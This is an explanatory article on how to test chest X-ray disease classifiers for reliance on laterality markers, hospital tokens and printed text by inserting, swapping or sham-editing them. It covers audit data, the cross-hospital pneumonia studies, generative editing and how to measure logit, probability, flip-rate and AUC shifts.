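# Testing chest radiograph classifiers by inserting or swapping markers and hospital tokens

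## Why would a chest radiograph classifier depend on a marker?

A chest radiograph is an X-ray image of the chest that doctors use to look for conditions such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Researchers train neural networks called classifiers to do part of this work. A classifier takes the image as input and returns a number for each disease. The image usually also shows a letter L or R near the edge, sometimes on a metal token whose shape is typical of the hospital, and it may include printed words such as PORTABLE. If these marks tend to appear with disease in the training images, the classifier can learn to predict disease partly from them. Researchers can test for this by editing only the marker on a real image and measuring how much the prediction changes.

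### Markers, tokens and printed text

The L or R is the laterality marker. Radiographers, who take the images, call it an anatomical side marker and add it because anatomy alone does not settle which side is which. In people with situs inversus, the heart and other organs are on the opposite side from usual. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an unmarked radiograph of such a patient, taken in a neonatal intensive care unit, that a clinician could easily misread. It also describes two cases in which staff working from unmarked radiographs of newborns put a chest drain into the wrong side, and one of the babies died.

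A radiographer can place a lead letter in the X-ray beam, so that it appears in the exposure itself, or add a letter to the digital image afterwards. Text that is part of the image's pixels is called burned-in text. The Society of Radiographers' *Use of anatomical side markers* (2014), which the society affirmed in 2024, treats letters added afterwards only as a backup, partly because a radiograph may be used as evidence in court. The Royal College of Radiologists' audit standard, *Which side is which?*, sets a target of 100% for markers placed before the exposure. Practice falls far short of this target. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found a correct lead marker on 20.2% of 421 images at an Australian children's hospital and a digital marker on nearly all the rest. In Malta, Attard, Couto and colleagues found markers on 430 of 500 radiographs,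 and about three quarters of those markers had been added after the exposure.

These habits matter to a classifier because they vary with how ill the patient is. Staff wheel a portable X-ray machine to the bedside when a patient is too sick to travel. None of the 56 portable images that Chung and colleagues checked met the lead-marker standard, against 23.5% of those taken in the department. In the earlier audit at the same hospital, Barry and colleagues found no marker on 52.2% of portable examinations, against 5.8% in the department. The hospital responded by giving each radiographer personal lead markers and fixing a spare set, without initials, to each portable machine. If staff use the spare set, portable images will carry a distinctive marker. Both audits covered children's radiographs of every body part, so the percentages will not carry over to adult chests, but the reasons for the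 difference (infection control, tubes in the way, a patient who cannot cooperate) probably will.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, noticed that metal laterality tokens often differed between adult hospitals. At one of them, Mount Sinai in New York, they learned only by looking through the images that the emergency department and the wards used portable machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted and had distinctive text for the side and for portable use. Pneumonia was present on 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency department images.

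### What a classifier outputs

The last step inside the network produces one number per disease, the logit, which can take any value from very negative to very positive. A fixed formula, the sigmoid function, converts the logit *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, −2 to 12%, and −4 to 1.8%. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting logit. Going from −4 to −3 raises the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, while going from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to 73%.

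To get a yes or no from a classifier, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability above which an image counts as positive. The threshold doesn't have to be 50%. Zech's 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, describes a radiograph with a predicted pneumonia probability of 5%, which was higher than that of 97.5% of the images in its dataset. The threshold determines the sensitivity (the share of diseased images that the classifier labels positive) and the specificity (the share of disease-free images that it labels negative). For a screening task, Zech and colleagues set the threshold to reach 95% sensitivity and accepted whatever specificity resulted.

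AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. That shift can still ruin the yes-or-no decisions made at a fixed threshold, which is a problem in practice. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, fixed each model's thresholds on one public dataset and applied them unchanged to three others, where many of the models flagged almost everything, with sensitivity above 0.9 and specificity close to 0.

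### How a marker comes to predict disease

Suppose a team pools radiographs from two hospitals. Hospital A has many very sick inpatients, and Hospital B sees mostly outpatients. Each hospital marks its radiographs with its own token. The team trains a classifier on 2,000 of the images and holds back 500 for testing. After training, it obtains another 250 from Hospital C. These counts are invented.

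| Images | Token | With pneumonia | Without | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, training | A | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Hospital B, training | B | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| Hospital A, test | A | 90 | 160 | 36% |
| Hospital B, test | B | 10 | 240 | 4% |
| Hospital C, outside test | C | 50 | 200 | 20% |

A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every image with token A above every image with token B has an AUC of 0.75 on these 500 test images. The 100 images with pneumonia and the 400 without make 40,000 pairs. In 21,600 of them, the pneumonia image has token A and the other has token B, so the rule orders them correctly. Another 16,800 pairs share a token and each count as half, which brings the total to 30,000 out of 40,000. At Hospital C, every image has the same token, so every pair is a tie and the rule's AUC is 0.5.

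A real network would combine the token with findings in the lungs. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The odds of pneumonia are 360 to 640 with token A and 40 to 960 with token B, a ratio of 13.5, or 2.6 on the logit scale. If a given lung finding is equally strong evidence in both hospitals, the best predictor for these data scores the same lungs 2.6 higher with token A than with token B. Training is working as intended when it produces this dependence, because the token improves predictions on the pooled data.

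A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Geirhos and colleagues described shortcut learning as a general failing of deep networks, which learn rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. For chest radiographs, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists text annotations and the patient's position among the common shortcuts. Sometimes the marker directly gives the label. In *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues (2022) wanted a network to tell left knees from right, so they cropped the side markers out of the training images because the network could otherwise "cheat" by using them.

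The held-out test images cannot reveal the dependence on the token, because they come from the same two hospitals as the training images. Token A appears with pneumonia as often in the test set as in training, so relying on it raises the test score. Adding more test images from these hospitals would only make the estimate of the inflated score more precise. Images from elsewhere can reveal the problem, and the score sometimes drops sharply. One network that Rafferty and colleagues trained on radiographs from a Boston hospital had an AUC of 0.879 on new images from that hospital and 0.501 on images from Stanford. Markers are one of several possible causes of such a drop.

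### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues found the pattern from the invented example in real data. They collected 158,323 frontal radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was labelled as present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The gap is partly due to differences between the patients, since most Mount Sinai images were portable inpatient scans and all the Indiana images were from outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because Mount Sinai images were labelled positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

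A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained at a single hospital had scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH on their own patients, so pooling the data did almost nothing to help distinguish sick from healthy patients within a hospital. The higher combined AUC came from pairs of sick and healthy patients from different hospitals. A trivial model that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate, and no image data, scored 0.861 on the combined set.

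At Indiana the pooled network scored 0.815, higher than the single-hospital networks (0.725 and 0.756), so it is not quite right to say, as people often do, that the model collapsed outside the hospitals it was trained on. Its pooled test score was still a poor predictor of its outside performance. These Indiana figures are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases.

In a more telling experiment, Zech and colleagues deliberately varied the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH. They built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the combined AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC was 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The confidence intervals at Indiana overlap,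 so the evidence that imbalance inflates the combined AUC is stronger than the evidence that it lowers the AUC at Indiana.

Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia model, to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which colour the regions that contributed most to an output, highlighted the metal token in the corner of the image. The token heatmap came from this hospital network, although Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe it as a finding about the pneumonia model. The hospital network did not need the token, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

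*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* presents heatmaps from networks that detect disease. In one radiograph of an enlarged heart, the network gave positive weight to the heart, the word PORTABLE and the L marker. In another, from a fixed machine, the area around the marker lowered the score. In a pneumonia case, the network gave negative weight to the suspicious patch of lung, but the image still ranked high because of its edges, the marker and the word PORTABLE. These are only a few examples on a coarse grid, and heatmaps don't show what the score would have been with a different marker.

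An outside test set would not settle whether a classifier's reliance on a token is a problem, either. Bell and Wang observe that one can object to the token on several grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails at other hospitals, no physician would use it, or it may lead to harm. These objections don't always apply together. For example, clinicians everywhere order bedside images for their sickest patients, so a classifier that relied on the word PORTABLE might do well at every new hospital but add little to what the ordering clinician already knew.

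### Changing the marker and keeping the patient

Networks can still tell where a radiograph comes from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal radiographs from each of four public datasets, cropped them to the lungs and blacked out the top two corners, where artefacts such as markers mostly sit. Their best network identified the source dataset with an F1 score of 99.28 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of a dataset's images that the network found with the share of its attributions that were correct). It scored 98.96 when the images showed only the lungs and heart. Rafferty and colleagues, who left the images' text in place, got 0.993 on a scale of 0 to 1. The outputs of medical image models trained for general use also contain some of this information. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge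 less under label supervision*, used such outputs to identify a radiograph's institution among 37 with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one.

Information about an image's source is therefore available to a disease classifier even without the marker. Comparing images that have token A with images that have token B cannot clearly show whether a given classifier uses the marker, because the two groups of patients also differ in their lungs.

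Editing the image removes that difficulty. An insertion test adds a marker to a radiograph and changes nothing else. A swap test replaces the marker with one from another source, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did with the text on COVID-19 radiographs, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. The patient stays the same, so the disease does too. Take an image from the invented Hospital A with a logit of −1, a pneumonia probability of 27%. If the network has learned the full 2.6 difference in logit and cannot distinguish the hospitals any other way, replacing token A with token B lowers the logit to −3.6 and the probability to 2.7%. With a threshold of 10%, the classifier would flag this patient before the edit but not after it.

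## How is a marker inserted or swapped without changing anything else?

Any edit to a radiograph changes more than the marker. It covers whatever was underneath, leaves a seam, and can disturb the automatic steps that prepare the image for the network. Testers try to keep these side effects small and make control edits to measure any that remain.

### From donor marker to network input

The tester first collects donor markers, which are markers from other radiographs. Because markers vary, the tester needs more than one from each hospital. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 classifier that relied heavily on the letter R, and notes that some images had no R and that the fonts differed. The tester should also choose the donors before seeing any predictions, to avoid favouring donors that change the score. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always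 need the image* (2026), the researchers replaced the whole radiograph rather than a marker. They selected the replacements before running the models and used the same ones for every model.

A letter that staff added on a computer is easy to redraw in the same font and grey level. A lead marker appears as a shadow with soft edges and grain, so it is better to cut one from a real radiograph. Cutting along its outline is safer than cutting a rectangle, which would include some of the donor's background, and that background may itself be a site cue.

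The tester then has to choose where to put the new marker. Pasting it exactly where the old one was tests only its appearance, while pasting it where the donor hospital usually puts its markers also tests position, which can be just as revealing. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, averaged all the images in each of four public collections. The markers were still visible in the averages, which can only happen if many of them sit in about the same place.

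The donor marker's size, brightness and blur should match how it would have looked on this radiograph. Radiographs differ in how many pixels they use per centimetre, so the tester may have to rescale the marker. Images stored with black and white inverted, like those from Mount Sinai's emergency department, need an inverted marker. But if one hospital's tokens really are larger or brighter than another's, making them equal removes part of the cue under test.

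Pasting itself is a weighted average at each pixel:

*edited* = *m* × *donor* + (1 − *m*) × *original*

The weight *m* is 1 inside the marker and 0 outside it, with intermediate values along a thin border to soften the seam. Wherever *m* is 0, the edited image is identical to the original, provided the tester saves it in a lossless format. Saving it as a JPEG would alter pixels throughout the image.

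The marker should be inserted or swapped before the image goes through the classifier's usual cropping and resizing. For example, a square radiograph might be 2,500 pixels wide, with a 100-pixel-wide token that begins 40 pixels from the edge. A common routine shrinks the image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which removes 16 pixels from each side. The shrunken token ends about 14 pixels from the edge, so it is cropped out before the image reaches the network. The prediction shift is then exactly zero and the classifier appears to pass, but the test has shown only that this pipeline removes markers in this position.

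Pasting the token in after resizing causes a different problem. Each pixel of the small image averages roughly ten by ten original pixels, so the tokens in the training images were blurred, and a sharp ten-pixel letter is unlike any of them. The network's output may not change, which would hide a real dependence on the token, or it may change because of the unusual sharpness, which would suggest a dependence that doesn't exist.

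Brightness adjustment is easier to overlook. Some pipelines stretch each image so that its brightest pixel becomes white. If the pasted marker is brighter than anything else in the image, the stretch darkens the rest of the radiograph, including the lungs. Running both versions through the pipeline and subtracting one from the other catches all of these errors. The difference should be visible at the marker and zero everywhere else, apart from a pixel or two of blur around it.

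### Five edits and their questions

| Edit | What it changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add a marker to an image without one | Presence, style and position together | Does the classifier respond to this marker at all? |
| Remove the marker | The same, in reverse | Did this prediction depend on the marker the image came with? |
| Move the marker | Position | Does it matter where the marker is? |
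| Swap within a hospital | The individual marker, but not the hospital's style | How much does the editing alone move the prediction? |
| Swap between hospitals | The hospital's style | Does the classifier use the marker as a sign of the hospital? |

Insertion works best on unmarked images, because adding a marker to an image that already has one produces a radiograph with two, which is rare in practice. Removing a marker leaves a hole that the tester has to fill with something plausible. *DDxBasis* (2026) reports this kind of edit on the black corners that appear when a film is rotated. The classifier's AUC was 0.046 higher when the rotation agreed with the usual pattern of disease than when it contradicted that pattern. Filling the corners with the brightness of the film's border reduced them from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, but the gap was still 0.051, so something else about those films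 was responsible.

The two kinds of swap are most useful together because both involve the same cutting, covering and pasting, but only the swap between hospitals changes what the marker reveals about the source. In both, an R should replace an R, in a place where an R belongs. An L there would contradict the anatomy, so a change in the classifier's output could be reasonable.

### Separating the marker from the rest of the image

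Swapping in both directions gives a two-by-two design. Suppose the tester takes 100 radiographs from each of the invented hospitals A and B and makes two versions of every one, with token A and with token B. The average logits for pneumonia, also invented, are:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Images from A | −1.0 | −2.8 |
| Images from B | −2.2 | −3.8 |

Each row compares the same patients with different tokens. Token A raises the logit by 1.8 on images from A and by 1.6 on images from B, an average of 1.7. Each column compares different patients with the same token. Images from A score 1.2 higher with token A and 1.0 higher with token B, an average of 1.1. The two hospitals' images differ by 2.8 with their own tokens, which is the sum of 1.7 and 1.1. The token therefore accounts for about 60% of the difference. The remaining 1.1 reflects both the sicker patients at Hospital A and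 every other site cue in the images, which this design cannot separate.

The token's effect is 0.2 larger on images from A than on images from B, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, apply the same arithmetic to classifiers that read an image and a text. They score all four combinations of original and altered inputs, measure each effect from a baseline and report the interaction separately. With token B on images from B as the baseline, the token contributes 1.6, the rest of the image 1.0 and the interaction 0.2. Splitting the interaction equally between the token and the rest of the image gives 1.7 and 1.1 again.

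If the interaction between token and image source is large, the token's effect can't be judged from one hospital's images alone. For example, images from A might score −1.0 with token A and −1.8 with token B, while images from B score −4.6 with token A and −3.8 with token B. A tester who edited only the images from A would conclude that token A raises the score by 0.8. On images from B it lowers the score by 0.8, so the average effect is zero. This network gives a lower score when the token and the image come from different hospitals, rather than using token A as a sign of pneumonia.

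The same pattern can arise if the tester pastes tokens only to create the mismatched combinations and leaves the matching ones untouched, because then only the mismatched images have a seam. To avoid this, the tester should also paste tokens from other A images into images from A, and do the same for B, so that all four groups contain a paste.

DeGrave and colleagues' swap allows the same calculation for one real pair of images. They exchanged the laterality markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph, whose markers differed in style because the images came from different collections. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives all four outputs. The positive image had a logit of 10.00 with its own marker and 4.37 with the other. The negative image's logit rose from −13.86 to −0.01 after the swap, which raised its predicted probability of COVID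 from about one in a million to almost 50%. On average, the marker changed the logit by 9.7 and everything else changed it by 14.1. The interaction was also large, since the marker moved the negative image's logit by 13.85 and the positive image's by only 5.63. One pair is not enough to explain this difference. Some of the change may also come from the editing itself, because the original images had no pasted marker.

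### Sham edits

To find out how much of the change in score comes from the editing itself, the tester makes a sham edit of similar size and method that carries no information about the source or the label. DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches, each the same size as the markers, between the positive and negative images. On the positive image, no patch lowered the score as much as the marker did. On the negative image, the p-value of 0.005 implies that four of the 1,000 raised it more than the marker did. Some of those patches may have carried diseased lung from the positive image. They repeated the test on ten positive and ten negative images, and the markers again changed the output more than the average random patch did.

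Random patches show that the effect doesn't come merely from replacing an area of this size. But most of them contain no bright, sharp-edged letter, so they cannot show that the classifier responds to this marker rather than to any bright object near the edge of the image, though other controls come closer to showing this.

A blank patch can be pasted over the same area as the marker, matched to the brightness of its surroundings. If the patch changes the prediction as much as the marker does, the change probably comes from what the edit hid. The risk of hiding something important depends on where the marker is placed. In an upright patient, the air from a small pneumothorax (collapsed lung) collects at the top of the chest, close to where many markers sit, so a careless paste could cover the only sign of it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* uses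 a related pair of controls, with one mask over the target and another in a corner.

A scrambled marker has the same pixels in a shuffled order. It keeps the brightness and much of the contrast but loses the letter and the outline, so it tests whether any bright, busy object would have the same effect. A response to the scrambled version doesn't rule out reliance on the marker, because brightness can be part of a hospital's style. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate a hospital with a very white object in the top left would respond to both versions.

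To check whether the seam affects the classifier, the tester can cut out the image's own marker and paste it back with the same softened border. Only the border changes, so any shift in the classifier's output comes from the cutting and blending. For an insertion test on an unmarked image, the tester can do the same with a marker-shaped piece of the image's own background.

The same-hospital swap controls for most of these side effects at once, because it hides a similar area, leaves a similar seam and adds a real marker. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) recommends this kind of control for photographs, using a placebo made by the same operation, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. Alavi recommends it because predictions that start out extreme will move after any large edit. The same should be true of radiographs. If a tester edits only the images with the highest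 scores, those scores will probably fall whatever the edit, and comparing them with unedited images would make every marker look important.

Another control makes the same edit but tests a classifier trained on images without the marker. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, drew symbols on test radiographs, either only on those with a disease or only on those without it. A network trained on images without symbols had an average AUC of 0.866 on the untouched images, 0.866 with symbols on the diseased ones and 0.865 with symbols on the others. If the symbols had consistently raised or lowered the scores, the AUC would have changed, since only one group had them. Drawing on a radiograph therefore need not have much effect by itself. This control requires training a second network, which is rarely possible when testing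 a commercial product.

None of these controls fully deals with images unlike any in the training data. A radiograph from Hospital B with Hospital A's token may never have appeared in training, so training does little to constrain the network's output for it. DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset is an extreme case, because all its positive images came from one collection and nearly all its negative ones from another. A large shift in output on such an image is good evidence that the network responds to the marker, but weaker evidence about how much the marker matters on ordinary images. This objection has limits, though, because every new hospital's images will combine markers and anatomy in unfamiliar ways, and the tester also wants to know how the network behaves on those.

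Researchers can avoid pasting by physically making the change before taking the image. DeGrave describes a study that compared a skin cancer classifier's outputs before and after someone marked the patient's skin with surgical ink. For radiographs, this would require a second X-ray exposure, which is hard to justify for a patient. A plastic model of a chest could still be used to check whether the network responds to pasted markers as it does to real ones.

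### Pasting or generating

A generative model, a network that produces images, can make the edit instead. It redraws the radiograph with the requested change and fills in plausible tissue where an object was removed. This is attractive for objects that are hard to cut out, such as a chest drain that crosses the lung, because no donor patch would show what that particular lung looks like without the drain. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, to take pacemakers and chest drains out of radiographs.

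But the model may redraw more than it should. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator can itself learn that pacemakers go with heart disease, and then remove signs of the disease along with the pacemaker. To limit this, they trained the network that guides the removal only on diseased patients and restricted the changes to a small region that the method identifies automatically. Some edits still changed more than the intended object.

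In their tests on radiographs from Stanford, removing or adding pacemakers changed the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by an average of 0.12 in either direction, even in a classifier whose training data had no link between the two. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. In a classifier that had learned a strong link, the average change was 0.36. Without the 0.12 for comparison, a reader would probably attribute the whole 0.36 to reliance on the pacemaker.

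In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) apply three checks that any generative edit should pass. Requesting no change should return the same image, making a change and then undoing it should restore the original, and attributes they did not ask to change should stay as they were. One version of their generator, adapted only partly to a new hospital's images, failed the first check, visibly distorting the area around the lungs when they requested no change. Adapting the part that encodes and decodes the image removed most of the distortion.

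A general image editor that followed written instructions did badly on the third check. After it changed whether a radiograph showed fluid around the lungs, a separate network recognised the patient's original sex in only 68% of the images, compared with 98% for one of Xing and colleagues' editors. Changes in a classifier's output after edits like these are hard to interpret. In *RoentMod* (2025), for example, adding one disease to a healthy radiograph also changed the predictions for all the other diseases tested, and two large models tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the researchers added. This may reflect shortcuts in the classifiers, as *RoentMod* concludes, but a trace that the generator leaves in every image could have the same effect.

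Generators can also fail to make the edit. In Alavi's experiments on photographs, the editor never managed to add or remove a watermark, and it successfully changed the background in only 14% to 43% of the edits that an automatic checker had accepted. If the watermark hasn't changed, stable predictions don't show whether the classifier relies on it. Alavi also trained a network to find edits that would sway the classifier and pass the checker, and the checker accepted 79% of the damaging edits in one experiment and 92% in another. The rate for ordinary edits is probably much lower, because they aren't optimized to pass the checker.

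For a laterality marker or hospital token, pasting is usually the better choice. The object is small and mostly sits outside the lungs, and the tester can prove that the other pixels are unchanged. A pasted marker may look artificial, but sham edits can measure that effect. Generation may subtly change the anatomy, which is much harder to control for because the tester doesn't know where the changes are. It is more useful for removing a marker that overlaps the body, and the tester can then copy only the filled-in patch into the original image so that the rest stays the same.

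### When a classifier should respond to a marker

Whether a classifier should respond to a swapped marker depends on what its developers wanted the output to mean. *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* (Filice and Frantz, 2019) describes models that label radiographs of nine body parts by side. Replacing an R with an L in one of these radiographs should change the output, because the marker establishes the side. Quinsten and colleagues wanted their network to tell left knees from right by the bones alone, so for them the same response was a failure.

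The reports that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used for one set of experiments record whether each finding is present, how severe it is and which side it is on. A classifier may need the R or L marker to give the side, for instance when the stored image is mirrored or the patient has situs inversus. Whether the lung is partly collapsed doesn't depend on the marker. So replacing an R with an L, and moving it to match, may properly change the reported side, but it should not change the presence or severity. Replacing Hospital A's R with Hospital B's R should change none of the three.

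The effect of adding a printed word is harder to judge, because a classifier may have good reason to use the word. Portable machines usually take the image from the front, which makes the heart look larger than it is, so a radiologist who sees the word PORTABLE allows for this before calling a heart enlarged. If a classifier did the same, adding the word would lower its score for an enlarged heart. In the heatmap that Zech published of such a case, the word raised the score instead, as one would expect if the network had learned that patients with portable images are more often ill. A tester should therefore write down before the test which outputs may change, and in which direction.

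## How is the shift in predictions measured?

An insertion or swap test gives two outputs for each image, one before the edit and one after. Testers can summarise these pairs in several ways, and the same dependence on a marker can look large on one scale and disappear on another.

### One marker, several answers

Suppose a marker adds 1.5 to a classifier's logit for pneumonia on every image, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. A probability of 0.10 becomes 0.33, 0.50 becomes 0.82 and 0.95 becomes 0.99. The logit shift is the same in all three cases, but the probability rises by 0.23, 0.32 and 0.04.

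Here is the effect of this marker on an invented test set of eight patients:

| Patient | Pneumonia | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Flips at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.9 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 0.99 | No |
| 2 | Yes | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | No |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.60 | 0.87 | No |
| 4 | Yes | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 5 | No | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Yes |
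| 6 | No | −1.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 7 | No | −2.2 | −0.7 | 0.10 | 0.33 | No |
| 8 | No | −3.9 | −2.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | No |

Let *z*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ be the logit and probability for image *i* before the edit, *z*ᵢ′ and *p*ᵢ′ the values after it, and *n* the number of images. The sign Σ means adding up over all the images. Three of the measures are averages:

mean shift in logit = Σ (*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ) / *n*

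mean shift in probability = Σ (*p*ᵢ′ − *p*ᵢ) / *n*

mean absolute shift = Σ |*p*ᵢ′ − *p*ᵢ| / *n*

For the eight patients, these come to 1.5, 0.22 and 0.22. The last two are equal because the marker raised every probability. The absolute version, which can also be computed on logits, ignores direction, so it stays above zero even when rises and falls cancel in the mean.

The flip rate depends on the decision threshold *t*, and it is best to count the two directions separately:

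upward flip rate = (number of images with *p*ᵢ ≤ *t* and *p*ᵢ′ > *t*) / *n*

downward flip rate = (number of images with *p*ᵢ > *t* and *p*ᵢ′ ≤ *t*) / *n*

At a threshold of 0.5, three of the eight images flip upward (37.5%) and none flip downward. Two of the three flips are new false alarms. The third happens to correct an error, because patient 4 has pneumonia that the classifier missed without the marker. A tester who knows the diagnoses should therefore also report flips separately for patients with and without the disease.

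If a marker raises the logit by 1.5, it can flip a prediction from negative to positive only if the logit starts less than 1.5 below the threshold's logit. The starting probability must then be between about 0.18 and 0.50 for a threshold of 0.5, or between about 0.012 and 0.05 for a threshold of 0.05, which a screening tool might use. In a clinic where almost every patient scores 0.02, the marker would flip almost all predictions at the 0.05 threshold but almost none at 0.5.

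Flip rates vary between classifiers. Xing and colleagues edited radiographs to add or remove fluid around the lungs, then ran the edited images through six public classifiers. The threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the classifiers. Even with each classifier set to its own best threshold, the flip rate on the same images ranged from 32% to 47%.

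The logit shift is better for comparing how strongly classifiers or versions of a classifier respond to a marker, since it depends less on the images' original predictions. However, when the probability is near 0 or 1, the logit can shift a lot while the probability barely changes. A change in logit from −14 to −10 is a shift of 4, although the probability only rises from about one in a million to one in 20,000. A few such images can dominate the mean, so it helps to report the median as well. Some products display only rounded percentages, and a displayed 0% or 100% has no finite logit. In that case the tester needs the raw output or has to work with probabilities.

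### Subtracting the effect of the edit

The example so far assumes that pasting the marker has no side effects. Suppose instead that the cutting and blending raise every logit by another 0.2, so that the measured shift is 1.7. A sham edit, made in the same way but carrying no information, should then raise the logit by 0.2. Subtracting one from the other recovers the marker's own contribution:

net shift for image *i* = *z*ᵢ(marker) − *z*ᵢ(sham)

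This formula does not depend on the original image. The tester compares the predictions for the marker and sham versions of each image and averages the differences.

On the probability scale, subtracting the sham shift isolates the marker's effect less exactly. Patient 7 starts at 0.10. The sham edit raises this to 0.12 and the marker edit raises it to 0.38, a net shift of 0.26. The marker alone would have added only 0.23, because the sham edit moved the image to a slightly steeper part of the curve between logit and probability. For flips, the tester can count the images whose predicted class differs between the sham version and the marker version.

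Subtracting the sham edit's average absolute shift from the marker edit's can give the wrong estimate of the marker's effect. Suppose pasting alone raises the logit by 0.5 on half the images and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, and the marker adds 1.5 to all of them. The marker edit then shifts half the images by 2.0 and the other half by 1.0, an average of 1.5. The sham edit's average absolute shift is 0.5, so subtracting the averages gives 1.0. Subtracting the signed shifts image by image gives the correct value, 1.5.

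Image-by-image subtraction works well only if the sham edit disturbs each image in the same way as the marker edit. If the two disturbances are unrelated, the subtraction adds noise, which leaves the mean net shift correct on average but makes the mean absolute shift too high. Averaging the logits from several sham edits per image removes some of this noise. Comparing one sham edit with another shows how large the absolute shift would be with no marker.

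### Why AUC can miss the marker

A marker that adds 1.5 to every logit cannot change AUC. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on imperfect measurements, gives a short proof that AUC stays the same under any change that keeps different scores in the same order.

Among the eight patients there are 16 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. Before the edit, the classifier orders 15 of them correctly, an AUC of 0.94. The result with the marker depends on which patients get it:

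| Which images have the marker | AUC | False positives at 0.5 | Missed cases at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 0.94 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Only those with pneumonia (aligned) | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Only those without pneumonia (conflicting) | 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Adding the marker to every image turns half of the healthy patients into false positives but does not change AUC. The conflicting set reveals the problem because only the healthy patients' scores rise, and some of them then score higher than patients with pneumonia. The aligned set makes the classifier look perfect. Palepu and Beam made both kinds of set with their drawn symbols. If a marker lowers the score, the effects of the two sets are reversed.

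The drop in AUC is not a pure measure of reliance either, because a classifier that separates patients well can rely on a marker as much as a poor one does and lose less AUC. In the conflicting set, a pair stays in the right order only if the patient with pneumonia originally scored more than 1.5 above the other. If every patient with pneumonia had started at least 2 above every patient without it, AUC would be 1.00 in all four rows, although the marker would still add 1.5.

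Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUC measures how the classifier would perform if it were ideally calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often the disease occurs. A hospital that starts using a new token gets the actual scores, and it probably chose its threshold for the earlier scores.

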